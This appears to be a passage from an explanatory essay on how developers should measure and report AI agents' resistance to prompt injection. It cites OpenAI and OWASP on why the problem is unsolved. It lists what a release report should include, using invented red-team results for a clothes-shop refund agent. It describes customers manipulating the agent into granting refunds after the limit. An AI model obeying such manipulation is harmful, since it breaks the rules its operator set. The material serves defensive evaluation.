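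OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Six months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). If they are right, waiting for an agent that nobody can fool means never releasing one. Banks issue cards even though thieves can steal them, and manage the losses with limits, monitoring and refunds. The comparison works for an agent that issues refunds, but much less well for one whose mistakes nobody can reverse.

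### What a release report should state

Official guidance from bodies such as NIST and CAISI helps more with methods than with deciding what rate is acceptable. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute hold the full set of attacks from the 2026 competition, so they could test later models on attacks that most developers have never seen. VentureBeat found no industry standard for measuring prompt injection and advises buyers to set their own pass mark and to treat any use without a published rate as untested.

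Until a standard exists, a release report should give readers enough to redo the loss calculation with their own numbers. The clothes shop's report could fit on a page, with these entries (the results are invented):

- The threat model and forbidden outcomes: for example, a dishonest customer with 50 conversations who wants a refund after the 30-day limit.
- The attackers and their effort: three specialists for two weeks, what they had broken before, and an automated attacker.
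- The tries allowed: 50 for each of 100 scenarios, and whether attackers could learn from their failures.
- Both success rates: 12 of 5,000 attempts (0.24%) and six of 100 scenarios.
- The same two rates with safeguards off, the version of each safeguard, and which customers get it.
- False positives and other costs to honest customers: out of 1,000 ordinary jobs, 20 failed because of the limits and 50 needed a clerk's approval.
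- What nobody tested: forged photos, attackers who return for months, and flaws in the software around the agent.
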